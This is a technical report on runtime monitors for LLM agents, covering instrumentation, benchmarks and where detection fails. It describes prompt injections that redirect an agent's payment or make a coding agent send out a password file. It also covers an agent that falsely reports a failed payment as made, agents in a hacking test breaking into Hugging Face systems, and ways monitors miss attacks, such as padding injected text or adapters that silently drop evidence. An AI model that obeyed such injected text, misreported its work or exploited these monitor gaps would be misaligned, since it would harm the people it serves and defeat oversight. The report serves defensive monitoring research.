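# Generic runtime monitoring of LLM agents: how well one monitor detects failures and attacks across frameworks and threat types

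## What is a generic runtime monitor, and what should it detect?

A runtime monitor is software that watches other software as it runs and raises an alarm when something goes wrong. In this report, the software being watched is an LLM agent, which is a large language model (LLM) with tools that let it act as well as write. Engineers usually build a monitor for one kind of agent or one kind of problem. A generic monitor should work across many kinds of both without being redesigned for each new one. How well any monitor does this is an open question, partly because people use "generic" to mean several different things.

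### An agent, a failure and an attack

An agent runs in a loop. The language model reads the conversation so far and writes either a message or a request to use a tool, such as a search engine or a mail account. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the conversation, which the model then reads again. The software that runs this loop is called the agent framework; examples include LangGraph and AutoGen. A trace records, in order, every message, tool call with its arguments, and tool result from one run.

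Suppose a small firm gives an agent access to its mailbox and bank account, and the bookkeeper asks the agent to pay the invoice that Harlow Print sent this morning. The agent searches the mailbox and finds an emailed invoice for £480. It calls the payment tool with that sum and the account number on file, receives a confirmation, and reports that the payment went through. The trace has six entries: request, search, email, payment call, confirmation, and report.

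Now suppose the bank's server is down. The payment tool returns a time-out error, the agent keeps calling it, and after four failed tries it reports that it has paid the £480. This is a failure, a run that goes wrong without an adversary. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) lists the common kinds: loops, tool errors that cause further errors, drift away from the goal, invented results, and corrupted content that the agent absorbs without any outward sign. The bookkeeper's agent shows two of these, a loop and an invented result.

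Suppose instead that the server works, but the email contains an extra line saying that the supplier has changed banks and that the assistant must pay £4,800 to a new account without troubling the bookkeeper, and the agent complies. This is an attack, which is an attempt by a user or an outside party to make the agent do harm. This type of attack is called prompt injection, because the text the agent reads contains instructions that redirect it. It can work because the model receives the bookkeeper's request and the contents of the email as one stream of text. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which an email search returns a message claiming that the search failed and asking the agent to delete a project folder.

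The attacker may also be the user. In a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look harmless. For example, a dishonest clerk might ask the agent to list suppliers that have been inactive for a year, then to change one supplier's bank account number, then to pay an old invoice from that supplier.

These three runs leave very different traces, so a monitor that detects one won't necessarily detect the others. The failure is easy to see because the trace contains four errors in a row and a report that contradicts them. In the injected run, every tool call succeeds, and the evidence is the mismatch between what the bookkeeper asked for and what the agent did. In the clerk's run, the agent does exactly what he asks at each step, so the evidence against him is only in the sequence of steps.

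### View, cadence and score

*A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines a monitor as "a device that reads a finite trace and yields a certain verdict". *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a monitor for agents more precisely, by its view (which part of the trace it reads), its cadence (at which entries it produces a score) and its scoring function (how it turns what it reads into a number).

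A monitor's view may be the whole trace so far, only the agent's latest message, or only the messages and tool results that reach the agent from outside. Some monitors also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. A narrow view can leave out the evidence. For example, if a monitor reads only the call that sends £4,800 to an account, the call looks like an ordinary payment. But Pramod and colleagues cite earlier work in which monitors often did better with less to read.

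How often a monitor should score an agent's activity depends mostly on money and delay. A monitor that scores every entry can warn earlier than one that waits until the run ends, but it quickly becomes expensive if the scorer is a language model. Dubey puts the cost of judging every step this way above the cost of running the agent.

The scoring function can be almost anything, from a few fixed rules to a language model. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes a monitor for failures that makes no calls to a language model. It halts the run at the second tool error or malformed tool call, and it withholds the answer if the answer contains a number that appears in no tool result. This takes a median of seven millionths of a second per trace, compared with 3.6 seconds for the agent's own language model. Such a monitor would stop the bookkeeper's failing run at the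 second time-out. It would let the injected payment through, because nothing returned an error and £4,800 appears in a tool result, the attacker's email. Pramod and colleagues use a method that needs much more computation. They instruct language models to rate how suspicious a trace is from 1 to 10 and average several ratings.

A score becomes an alarm when it reaches the threshold. Write *σₜ* for the score at entry *t*, *C* for the set of entries that the monitor scores, and *θ* for the threshold. The first alarm then comes at

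*t\** = min { *t* ∈ *C* : *σₜ* ≥ *θ* },

and if no score reaches *θ* there is no alarm. Say a monitor scores the agent's own entries in the injected run, which are the search, the payment call and the report, at 1, 8 and 6. With the threshold at 7 the alarm comes at the payment call. With the threshold at 9 it never comes.

### Raising an alarm and stopping the agent

Leucker and Schallhart distinguish online monitoring, which scores a run while it is under way, from offline monitoring, which works from the record afterwards. An offline monitor can analyse the whole trace without a time limit. It can show how the firm lost £4,800, but it will not prevent the loss.

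An online alarm will not prevent it either, unless something acts on the alarm. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) explains that to block a payment, the software between the agent and the tool must hold the call until the monitor returns its verdict. If the software only reports the call as it passes, even a correct verdict comes too late to block the payment and can only lead to an escalation or a repair. Every action with an effect must also pass through a point where the software can hold it, so the guarantee fails if even one tool bypasses the software. A blocked payment also stays in the trace as an attempt, and a monitor that counts any past attempt as a permanent violation will block the bookkeeper's next payment even if it is proper.

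The question became pressing in 2026. OpenAI reports in its August *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that a security tool raised an alert on June 27 about activity that staff traced to agents in a test of hacking ability. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. Between July 11 and 13, agents in such tests broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI now aims to monitor the chain of thought in every workload where a model has tools, which would require very general monitoring.

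The same report has examples of each arrangement. OpenAI's investigators reviewed recorded chains of thought after the event. Its live monitors page staff, who can end an experiment. In Codex, its coding agent, an optional "auto-review" mode has another model check tool calls that need elevated permissions before they run.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Imagine that the firm's agent completes 1,000 runs, of which 50 are bad, and that a monitor flags 135 of them.

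| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Good runs | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of bad runs that the monitor flags, which is 40 of 50, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of good runs that it flags, which is 95 of 950, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are bad, which is 40 of 135, or about 30%. Prevalence is the share of all runs that are bad, which is 50 of 1,000, or 5%. If prevalence falls, precision also falls, even though the monitor has not changed.

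Recall means little on its own, since a monitor that flags every run has a recall of 100%. Lowering the threshold catches more bad runs but also flags more good ones. Pramod and colleagues therefore keep the false-positive rate below 10% and report recall under that limit because, they argue, an operator can tolerate stopping only a small part of its legitimate traffic.

Many papers report AUROC (or AUC), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the area under a curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold, and it equals the probability that a random bad run scores higher than a random good one. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and one that assigns scores at random has 0.5. AUROC does not depend on prevalence, so it is useful for comparing tests with different mixes of good and bad runs. But it includes thresholds that nobody would use,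 such as those that flag half of all good runs, so a monitor with a good AUROC may still catch little at a false-positive rate that an operator would accept.

Raw results also need to be compared with chance. When the lightweight monitor from *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* was applied to agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small, older OpenAI model, it withheld the answer on 33.5% of tasks, and the share of tasks that ended in a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have lowered that share to 37.1%, so only about 4 points of the 23-point drop came from telling bad runs from good ones.

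### Two older fields

Most of this vocabulary comes from runtime verification, a branch of computer science that checks a running program against a written specification. An engineer writes down a property, such as "no payment before approval", often in temporal logic, and a tool turns it into a monitor. Leucker and Schallhart contrast this with model checking, which examines every execution that a model of the system allows. Runtime verification examines only the run that happens, so it can handle a system whose inner workings nobody can describe, such as an LLM agent. They also call for a third verdict, "inconclusive", beside true and false. If no unapproved payment has occurred so far, the verdict is inconclusive, because the next step may still break the property.

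In this field, a failure is any deviation of observed from required behaviour, which would include the injected payment. The narrower definition covers only deviations not caused by an adversary, so it separates failures from attacks. Both definitions require someone to specify the required behaviour. "No payment before approval" is fairly easy to express in logic, but "no invented results" is much harder, which limits monitors built on written rules.

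Intrusion detection, the search for break-ins on computers and networks, offers an alternative to written rules. It has long used two methods. One matches activity against signatures of known attacks, so it misses new attacks. The other builds a profile of normal activity and flags departures from it, called anomalies. Dorothy Denning's 1987 model, which many later systems drew on, was already meant to be generic, in that it was independent of the platform, the vulnerability and the type of intrusion.

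Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson gave the classic objection to anomaly detection in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). They observed that researchers had published many papers on detecting anomalies with machine learning, but hardly anyone used it on a working network. Machine learning is good at finding things that resemble its training examples, while an anomaly detector must find things that don't. Treating everything unfamiliar as hostile makes sense only in a closed world, where the training data cover all normal behaviour, and network traffic is too varied for that. Errors also take up analysts' time, because they have to investigate each alarm without knowing whether the unusual activity is a problem. Sommer and Paxson advised keeping a detector's scope narrow and knowing which attack it is meant to find.

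Agents operate in, if anything, a more open world than networks do. For example, a firm's first payment to a new supplier is unusual but proper. But a language model can interpret the meaning of a trace, which the detectors of 2010 could not do with network traffic, so it may now be easier to tell whether unusual behavior is harmful.

### Generic over what?

A monitor can be generic across agent frameworks, the agents' language models, their tools and tasks, or types of threat, and a monitor that is generic in one of these ways may not be generic in the others.

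Frameworks record the same payment under different names and in different fields, so a monitor that reads one format may be unable to read another. Changing the language model doesn't change the format, but it does change the agent's behavior, such as how much it writes and how often it retries. New tools and tasks change what counts as normal. A rule that halts a run at the second tool error suits a payment agent, but it would stop many healthy programming sessions, where commands often fail. Threats vary the most. Zhang and colleagues list fourteen categories, including prompt injection, unbounded loops, leaks of sensitive data and model theft. Someone who steals a model by sending it thousands of queries may leave nothing odd in any single trace, so a monitor that reads one run at a time is unlikely to cover the whole list.

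Ferrando has built an interface that is generic over the source of events. It converts events from LangGraph, MCP (a standard for connecting agents to tools) and A2A (a standard for communication between agents) into one common form. Each property still needs its own monitor and configuration, as the paper's title indicates.

Dubey measured this gap on 2,823 runs from three frameworks and four language models, a wide range for this literature. The monitors that worked from the agent's behaviour caught only 28% of the cases in which corrupted content had entered the run. Adding a check on the content itself raised this to 59%, but the check did not help on frameworks where the corruption left the text of the tool results unchanged. The behaviour-based monitors could therefore read several frameworks and still miss most failures of one kind. These results come from a single preprint that nobody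 has yet replicated.

The benchmark of Pramod and colleagues, also an unreplicated preprint, holds the format fixed and varies the threat. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation had an AUROC of 0.52 on prompt injection, which is close to chance. The choice of good runs must explain much of this, because they also contained the malicious text and differed from the bad runs in that the agent refused to obey it. A monitor that reacts to malicious text will score both alike. Monitors that judged the agent's action reached 0.99 on injection and 0.95 on decomposition attacks. This is good evidence that they generalize across these two threats, but not across agents, because a single model, Gemma 4 26B-A4B, wrote the harmful steps in both sets of traces.

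## How can one monitor read agents built on different frameworks?

A monitor reads records that other software makes of an agent's run, so the builder of a generic monitor must first decide where to make those records. When the bookkeeper's agent pays an invoice, the tool call goes from the language model to the framework and then to the payment tool, often over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and the operating system sends the data across the network. An engineer can record the run at any of these points. Records made inside the framework contain the most information about what the agent was trying to do, but every framework makes them differently. Records made further from the framework depend less on it, but they also contain less information about the agent's purpose.

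### Callbacks inside the framework

Many frameworks let a developer register a callback, a function that the framework runs at set moments, such as just after a tool returns. *A^2E* (2026) describes an auditing engine that collects events at the points each framework exposes. An adapter for each framework translates these events into a shared vocabulary, so the rest of the engine stays the same when someone adds a framework. *AgentTrace* (2026) describes a similar system that also records the agent's plans and reasoning steps and links them to the actions that follow.

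Code inside the framework can read the user's request, the full prompt, the model's messages and its choice of tool. Some evidence is hard to get anywhere else. For example, to detect prompt injection, Zhang and colleagues recommend logging where the framework inserts a tool's output in the final prompt, because models are more likely to follow instructions that come near the end.

Callbacks need one adapter per framework, which someone must update whenever the framework's interface changes. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that callbacks also lose track of anything the agent starts outside the framework. If the agent runs a shell script, the callback records the command and its output, but not which files the script read or which servers it contacted. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) notes that a recorder inside the agent's process shares memory and environment variables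 with the agent, so an attacker who gains control of that process may be able to alter the record.

### A layer between the decision and the tool call

A callback that only reports a payment cannot stop it, whereas *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a layer that holds each tool call until a separate server has checked it. After a developer adds two lines to the program, AEGIS patches the client libraries it uses to call language models. When a model's response contains a tool call, the patched library suspends the agent and sends the tool's name and arguments to the server. The server extracts all the text from the arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting, and compares it with 22 patterns for attacks such as database injection and the theft of sensitive files. It then applies the operator's policies and either allows the call, blocks it or refers it to a person, who has five minutes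 to decide.

AEGIS takes little work to integrate because it looks for tool calls in the model's response, whatever the framework. Yuan and colleagues report support for 14 frameworks in Python, JavaScript and Go, though they count model providers such as Anthropic and Mistral as well as agent frameworks such as CrewAI. AEGIS misses any call that does not go through a patched library, such as a request that a script sends directly to a server.

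Yuan and colleagues measured detection, but they report the results by type of attack, not by framework. AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in a set they compiled from known techniques. It also flagged 6 of 500 harmless tool calls (1.2%), all ordinary database queries with an "or" condition. These results show how well the 22 patterns worked on those tests, while 14 is only the number of integrations. The patterns would probably miss the injected payment of £4,800, because a sum and an account number don't resemble a database attack or a stolen file. The firm would need to write its own policy on payments.

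### A proxy on MCP traffic

Because MCP is a shared standard, a proxy between the agent and its tools can read the traffic of any framework that uses it. The proxy in *Epistemic Guard* runs as a separate process, which keeps it out of the agent's memory. It matches each request to its response and distinguishes four outcomes:

- the tool succeeded;
- the tool ran but reported an error;
- the server rejected the request before running the tool;
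- the server crashed during the call.

In the bookkeeper's failing run, the proxy would record four payment calls that ran and failed, so no successful call would support the agent's claim to have paid £480. The record still wouldn't prove that the money stayed in the account, because a payment tool can time out after the bank has made the payment.

This kind of proxy doesn't need a separate adapter for each framework, and may not need changes to the tools either. *MCPGuard* (2025), which reviews several ways to monitor MCP traffic, describes one that requires no architectural changes to existing servers.

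However, the proxy captures only what passes between the agent and its MCP tools. It misses tools that the framework calls directly, and it normally has no access to the bookkeeper's request, so it can't check whether the payment matches. It also doesn't record what a tool does after receiving a call. *MCPShield* (2026) explains that the protocol does not expose this by default, although an operator who hosts the tool can add logging. If a dishonest payment tool sent the money elsewhere and returned the usual confirmation, the traffic would look normal.

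### Standard telemetry

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. It represents each operation as a span, which has a start, an end and a set of named attributes. Its conventions for generative AI specify these names and now cover agents, workflows and MCP operations, according to *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026). If every framework followed the conventions, one monitor could read all their spans without a separate adapter for each framework.

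But the conventions leave out much of what a monitor needs. In OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the span for a tool call should include the tool's name, but the operator must turn on recording of the call's arguments and result. Software should also not record instructions, messages or model outputs by default, because they can be sensitive and very large. With these defaults, a monitor could still detect the bookkeeper's failing run from its four payment calls with errors. The injected run would contain one successful payment call without the sum, account number or email, so it would look the same as a proper payment. Developers must also add spans by hand for any tools that the automatic recording does not cover.

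The attribute names are also still changing. The conventions have the status "Development", so they are not yet stable. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists attributes that the project has renamed or removed, including the old ones for prompts and completions. OpenTelemetry also tells developers of existing recording software not to switch to the new names by default, so a monitor may have to read both versions for some time. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, calls the lack of a unified trace schema a central open problem and finds few schemas that cover reasoning, tool calls, memory and changes to outside systems together.

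### Operating-system events

The monitor can also run outside the agent's software. Zheng and colleagues built AgentSight with eBPF, which runs small, verified programs inside the operating system's kernel. AgentSight attaches to the encryption library, where it can read the messages between the agent and the language model as plain text. It also records system events, such as when the agent or a program it started opens a file or connects to a server.

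To work out which messages caused which events, AgentSight then checks which process started which, whether an event follows a model response within 100 to 500 milliseconds, and whether the same text, such as a file name, appears in both. A second language model reads the combined trace and judges whether it is suspicious.

In one test, a coding agent that had been told to build a program read a web page containing a hidden prompt. The prompt got the agent to send the system's password file to an outside server by presenting this as a step in the build. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and the second model gave the trace a high-confidence attack score. In another test, AgentSight identified a loop in a research agent built with CrewAI. The method therefore worked on more than one framework without changes to the agents' code. But the evaluation consists of three case studies and reports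 no recall or false-positive rate, so it doesn't establish how reliable the detection is. Zheng and colleagues also measured an average slowdown of 2.9% across three tasks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

The AgentSight paper argues that monitoring agents at system interfaces will last because these interfaces change much more slowly than agent frameworks. That seems right for system events, but messages to the language model still come in each provider's own format. The operator also needs deep access to the machine, which rules out agents that run on someone else's servers. When an agent calls a remote tool, AgentSight can read the request but can't see what the tool does with it. It may also lose track of work that the agent hands to a program already running on the same machine, such as a job scheduler, because that program is not a descendant of the agent's process.

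### One tool call in two formats

A monitor that reads records from several frameworks usually converts them into a common schema. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) describes one such schema, with adapters for Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and others. The table shows the conversion of one failed payment call, using simplified records.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Common record |
|---|---|---|---|
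| Type of request | tool_use | function_call | tool_call |
| Tool | pay_invoice | pay_invoice | pay_invoice |
| Arguments | a structured object with the sum (480) and the account | the same values in a string of text | the same values in a string of text |
| Type of result | tool_result | function_call_output | part of the same tool_call |
| Content of result | "Request timed out" | "Request timed out" | "Request timed out" |
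| Error marker | yes | no, only the text | none, unless the adapter adds one |

The common record also includes the time, the agent's identity and role, the position of the call in the run and a reference to the original format. A monitor can now read both calls the same way, but the conversion may have lost information. If the adapter copies only the result's text, it drops Claude Code's error marker. A rule that stops the agent at the second tool error would then have to detect errors from their wording.

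The common schema also combines two records that both frameworks write separately, one for the request and one for the result. The combined record is complete only after the tool has run, which is fine for an audit but too late to block a payment. The schema has only two kinds of action, tool calls and messages between agents, so it has no obvious place for an agent's private reasoning.

Solozobov (2026), in *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*, made a broader comparison by converting one example from each of six trace formats into a common schema and checking which of seven properties he could recover. He could recover the agent's action from all six formats and the model's reasoning from none. The other properties varied by format. For example, three formats had no record of the policy that applied to the decision, and two had no record of the system's state after the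 action.

The study is small, with one handmade example per format, and Solozobov wrote both the schema and the conversion software. Different examples or better conversion software might have preserved more. Still, the results suggest that a monitor that needs only the agent's actions will be easier to move between formats than one that also needs the agent's reasons or the policy it was under.

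### When the evidence never reaches the decision

A record can also contain everything the monitor needs but get lost before the monitor acts on it. *Monitor-Validity Failures* (Liao, 2026) studied this problem in public software for LLM safety and agents. In one case, a developer had configured NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for checking a language model's inputs and outputs, to block any output that matched a certain text pattern. The detector found a match and returned a positive result, but the software had no instruction connecting that result to the decision to block, so the output went through.

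To confirm such cases, Liao uses a test called a canary contract. The tester takes the versions of the software from just before and just after a repair, and places a harmless marker, such as the name of a forbidden tool or a fake password, only on the path that the repair changed. If the marker were also elsewhere, the monitor might catch it there and hide the fault. The test checks whether the monitor received the marker and, where the monitor can block or redirect something, whether it did so. A case counts only if the old version misses the marker, the new version catches it, and there is evidence that the monitor should have caught it all along. Crashes don't count because the test is for silent failures.

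Liao screened 195 public code changes and issue reports, along with candidates from other searches, and confirmed 18 cases across 11 groups of projects. Of these, 14 affected a point where the software enforces a decision, for example by blocking content or pausing a tool call. The other four affected the evidence available to a later check or to people reading the logs. The cases fall into four families, according to what went wrong first:

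- **Carrier.** The evidence moves to a part of the record that the monitor doesn't check. In Invariant, a tool for analysing agent traces, the analyser found a forbidden call nested inside a message. The label marking the call as pending was attached only to the outer message, so the software discarded the finding.
- **Adapter.** The detector works, but its result does not lead to the right action, as in the NeMo Guardrails case.
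- **Authority.** Two parts of the record disagree and the monitor trusts the wrong one. For example, it may read a harmless text field while the real tool call is in a separate structured field.
- **Surface.** The framework adds a new kind of input or output that the monitor doesn't cover, such as images or text that arrives in pieces.

Ordinary software tests can easily miss these faults. Liao compared tests on five of the cases, and the usual functional checks passed in all five. In two of them, checking that the monitor had received the marker was not enough, because the fault came later, between the detector and the action.

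Liao's study shows that these faults occur in several widely different projects and can disable a monitor without any visible error, but its counts do not estimate how common they are. Liao looked for likely cases and kept those that he could reproduce reliably. A random batch of 55 code changes contained no confirmed cases, but that doesn't give a rate for working systems, since faults that nobody has repaired would not appear in it. The study also does not show that updates broke monitors that used to work, because it compares a faulty version with a repaired one and does not establish in any of the 18 cases that an earlier version worked.

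This matters for any claim that a monitor works across frameworks. The detector may be completely neutral between frameworks, but the adapters that supply its evidence and carry out its decisions are not. Suppose a detector catches 90% of bad runs when it receives the full evidence. A company runs equal numbers of agents on 14 frameworks, with the same share of bad runs on each, and two of the adapters silently lose the evidence. If the detector catches nothing without that evidence, overall recall falls to

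12/14 × 90% ≈ 77%,

and recall on the two affected frameworks is zero. A benchmark that feeds complete traces straight into the detector would still report 90%. To find the fault, the company would have to send a harmless marker through each of the 14 adapters, check that the monitor takes the right action, and repeat the test whenever a framework or adapter changes.

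## How is it tested whether a monitor is generic?

Researchers test a monitor on runs that differ from its training data, because it may receive complete evidence from every framework and still recognise only the kinds of run it was trained on. A good result is stronger evidence that the monitor is generic when the difference is greater.

### Seven tests, from weak to strong

Suppose a researcher has 10,000 labelled traces of office agents and uses 8,000 to train a monitor and 2,000 to test it. The easiest way to divide them is a random split, which gives the test set the same tasks, tools and attacks as the training set. A monitor that passes can tell good runs from bad ones within this collection, but it may not be able to do so on traces from elsewhere.

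A stricter test keeps whole tasks out of the training data. For example, the monitor might be trained on agents that pay invoices and then tested on agents that use the same mailbox and bank tools to chase late payers. A pass shows that the monitor hasn't just memorised what a normal run of each task looks like. If the test agents also use tools absent from the training data, such as another bank's payment tool, a pass shows that the monitor doesn't depend on particular tools.

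The researcher can also hold out a whole domain, such as medical records, so that the tasks, tools and vocabulary all change together. A monitor that passes this test can work in a new domain. But the traces still come from one dataset, and they may share wording that makes bad runs easy to recognise. Testing on another benchmark removes most of that help, because other people wrote the tasks, built the attacks and decided what counts as a bad run. A monitor that passes this second test relies on patterns that hold outside a single dataset.

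To test a monitor on an unseen framework, the researcher runs the same tasks in two frameworks, such as LangGraph and AutoGen, then trains the monitor only on the LangGraph runs and tests it on the AutoGen runs. A pass shows that the monitor can handle a new format and a new agent loop, provided that the traces go through the adapters it would use in practice. To test it on an unseen threat, the researcher might train it on prompt injection and test it on decomposition attacks or failures. A pass shows that it can detect a type of problem it was not trained on.

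This order is only approximate. A new benchmark may use the same framework and type of attack as the old one, so a monitor that passes there may still not be generic over frameworks or threats. Prompted monitors, which are general language models instructed to judge a trace, have no training set to split. But their developers may have adjusted the instructions while testing on a benchmark, which would make that benchmark an unfair test.

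### Tool coverage

"Unseen tools" is a matter of degree, since a test may contain some familiar tools and some new ones. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measure this with tool coverage, the share of tool calls in the test set whose tool also occurred in the training data. Let *mᵢ* be the number of tool calls in test trace *i*, and *kᵢ* the number of those calls whose tool occurred in training. Tool coverage is then

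*κ* = Σ *kᵢ* / Σ *mᵢ*,

where both sums run over all the test traces. Abbasi and colleagues count a tool as known only if it occurs in a good training run.

Suppose the training runs use three tools, which search mail, read mail and pay invoices. One test trace has four calls, all to these tools. Another has six calls, two to the mail search tool and four to a new tool that transfers funds. Six of the ten calls go to familiar tools, so coverage is (4 + 2) / (4 + 6) = 60%. This is lower than the share of tools that are familiar, three in four, because the agent calls the new tool so often.

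Coverage depends on tool names, so it falls if a bank renames its payment tool, even though the tool does the same thing as before. It also stays high if two firms use the same name for tools that behave differently, even though the behavior is new to the monitor.

### Four benchmarks

Public benchmarks differ greatly in how their traces were produced and what their labels mean. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced an environment in which live agents carry out tasks while under attack. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that the agents use simulated email, banking, travel and Slack tools, and that the attack text is placed where untrusted text would naturally appear, such as in the body of an email. After each run, fixed rules check the state of the environment, for example whether money has moved.

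Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *AgentDrift*, had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, write whole traces, including the tool results and labels, without running any agent or tool. The traces include hard negatives, which are harmless runs that look suspicious. In one, a colleague asks for a report to be sent to the company's own audit address. A manual check of 1,200 traces found that 99.6% were correctly labelled. Llama's own review of the finished traces was much less reliable. It rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 hard negatives, largely because they contained suspicious text.

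RAS-Eval exists in two versions. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) uses an early release that contains recorded runs. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a rewritten version that observes the environment throughout each run and checks the record against temporal-logic properties. It can therefore catch a script that creates a forbidden folder and deletes it before the run ends, which a check of the final state would miss. This version runs in eight frameworks, including LangChain and AutoGen. The paper uses it to evaluate agents, but recordings of its runs could also be used to test monitors on unseen frameworks.

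*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also contains traces generated by a language model, but its safe and unsafe versions come from the same scenario, which should make them harder to tell apart by topic alone. Human reviewers checked all 1,000 traces.

| Benchmark | Construction | Size | Traces | What counts as a bad run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Live agents in four simulated settings, with attack text in the data they read | 97 tasks and 629 security tests; over 900 combinations in a later description | Recorded, if researchers save the runs | The attacker reached the goal |
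| AgentDrift | A language model wrote each trace and labelled every step | 12,536 traces: 4,000 ordinary good runs, 1,500 hard negatives, 1,500 resisted attacks and 5,536 successful attacks | Synthetic | The agent took at least one step for the attacker |
| RAS-Eval, early release | Normal runs from eight language models, attacked runs from one | 80 tasks; 605 normal and 3,797 attacked runs | Recorded | The attack altered tool inputs, tool outputs or both |
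| RAS-Eval, rewritten | Agents in eight frameworks, with attacks through tool results, tool descriptions and code | 200 normal and 800 attack tasks | Recorded | The run broke a written security property |
| ATBench | A language model wrote paired safe and unsafe traces | 503 safe and 497 unsafe traces | Synthetic | The agent behaved unsafely; a resisted attack counts as safe |

The benchmarks can label the same run differently. Suppose the bookkeeper's agent reads the injected email and adds the attacker's account as a payee, but then notices the deception and pays Harlow Print's usual account. The attack succeeded under AgentDrift's definition, because one step served the attacker, but failed under AgentDojo's, because the attacker received no money. A monitor that flags the run would therefore be scored as correct on AgentDrift and wrong on AgentDojo.

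### How memorised tasks inflate the score

Zavrak's experiment on RAS-Eval shows how much the choice of test can matter. The detector uses the tool calls from a finished run to classify it as normal or attacked. One version uses only metadata, which consists of the tool's name, a number computed from the arguments and the length of the response. Another uses the content of the arguments and responses, which a small language model converts into numbers that represent their meaning. Zavrak trained and tested each version on a random split, and again on a split where the training and test sets had no tasks in common.

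| AUROC | Random split | Unseen tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | 0.898 | 0.640 | 0.258 |
| Content | 0.992 | 0.891 | 0.101 |

A detector that used only metadata looked good on the random split but was only modestly better than chance on new tasks. Zavrak attributes this to memorisation. Different tasks use different tools, so the detector can identify the task from the tool names. If that task was in the training data, the detector may have learned how often its runs were attacked. It may also have learned the normal length of the response and flag anything longer or shorter. These patterns don't help with a new task.

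The content version lost less, which suggests that it learned more about the attacks themselves. But it may also have learned to recognise one language model's writing style, which the stricter split would not prevent, because all the attacked runs came from GLM-4-Flash while the normal runs came from eight models. Zavrak found that metadata did not reveal which model had produced a run, but could not rule out that content did. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because the results are averages of only three repeats and each test set of unseen tasks contains only about 16 of the 80 tasks.

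Holding out tasks for testing helps only if they really differ from the training tasks. On AgentDrift, Abbasi and colleagues trained a detector that only counted how often the agent called each tool. Its AUROC was 0.777 on the random split and 0.788 on unseen tasks, so the random split showed no sign of inflating the score. All the tasks in an AgentDrift domain use the same set of tools, and tool coverage is 100% in both tests. A detector can therefore do well on AgentDrift's unseen tasks and still depend heavily on familiar tools. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the tool names, some detectors did much worse.

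### Shortcuts in the data

A shortcut is a feature that separates good runs from bad ones in a particular dataset without being what makes them good or bad. Pinjari and Saint-Germain tried to rule out shortcuts in AgentDrift by training a simple classifier on six surface features, such as the number of steps, suspicious keywords and recipients outside the company. It caught only 55.4% of the attacks, and they concluded that a monitor must model the sequence of steps to solve the benchmark.

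Abbasi and colleagues then tried a classifier that uses only the frequencies of words and word pairs, not the order of the steps. It reached an AUROC of 0.999. Each category of trace in AgentDrift came from a different prompt with one worked example, so the language model's wording differed between categories. For instance, "2026" occurs in 74% of the ordinary good runs in the training data but in fewer than 5% of the attacked ones. Removing all digits changed the AUROC by at most 0.001, so the differences must be spread over many words. The benchmark is therefore much easier than the first test suggested, and a high score on it is weak evidence that a monitor recognizes attacks rather than differences in wording.

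Pinjari and Saint-Germain found other shortcuts themselves. Of the tool results that carry an injection, 28.9% mention an address at the same invented domain name. Each trace also has a fictional user with an employer and contacts, and in four of the five domains most of these users appear in only one category of trace. A program that only looked up the user in the training data and guessed that user's most common category was right 86.1% of the time about whether a run was attacked. Always guessing the larger class would have been right 55.8% of the time.

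They recommend replacing names with placeholders, or keeping each fictional user in either the training data or the test data, but not both. But when Abbasi and colleagues separated the users this way, none of their detectors did measurably worse. Either the detectors had not used this shortcut, or they had others that worked just as well.

AgentDojo has a simpler shortcut. Five fixed strings from its attack texts occur in 99.6% of the successful attacks that Abbasi and colleagues examined and in none of the good runs. A rule that searches for these strings has an AUROC of 0.998. But the strings also occur in 94.7% of unsuccessful attacks, so the rule detects attempts to hijack the agent, not whether they succeeded. It would also miss the false invoice from Harlow Print unless the attacker used one of the five strings.

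Attackers can control some shortcuts. In AgentDrift, attacked runs tend to have shorter tool results than good ones. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to each injected result, the recall of a detector that used both tool counts and general behaviour fell from 77% to 3%. They did not check whether the longer injections would still fool an agent.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

Testing on a dataset that was not used in training can limit the effect of shortcuts. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) did this for classifiers of malicious prompts, which judge a single text rather than a whole trace. Fomin collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets and trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal activations as it read each prompt. In ordinary cross-validation, which repeats a random split until every prompt has been in a test set, the AUROC was 0.996. When Fomin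 instead left out each dataset in turn, training on the others and testing on the one left out, the AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

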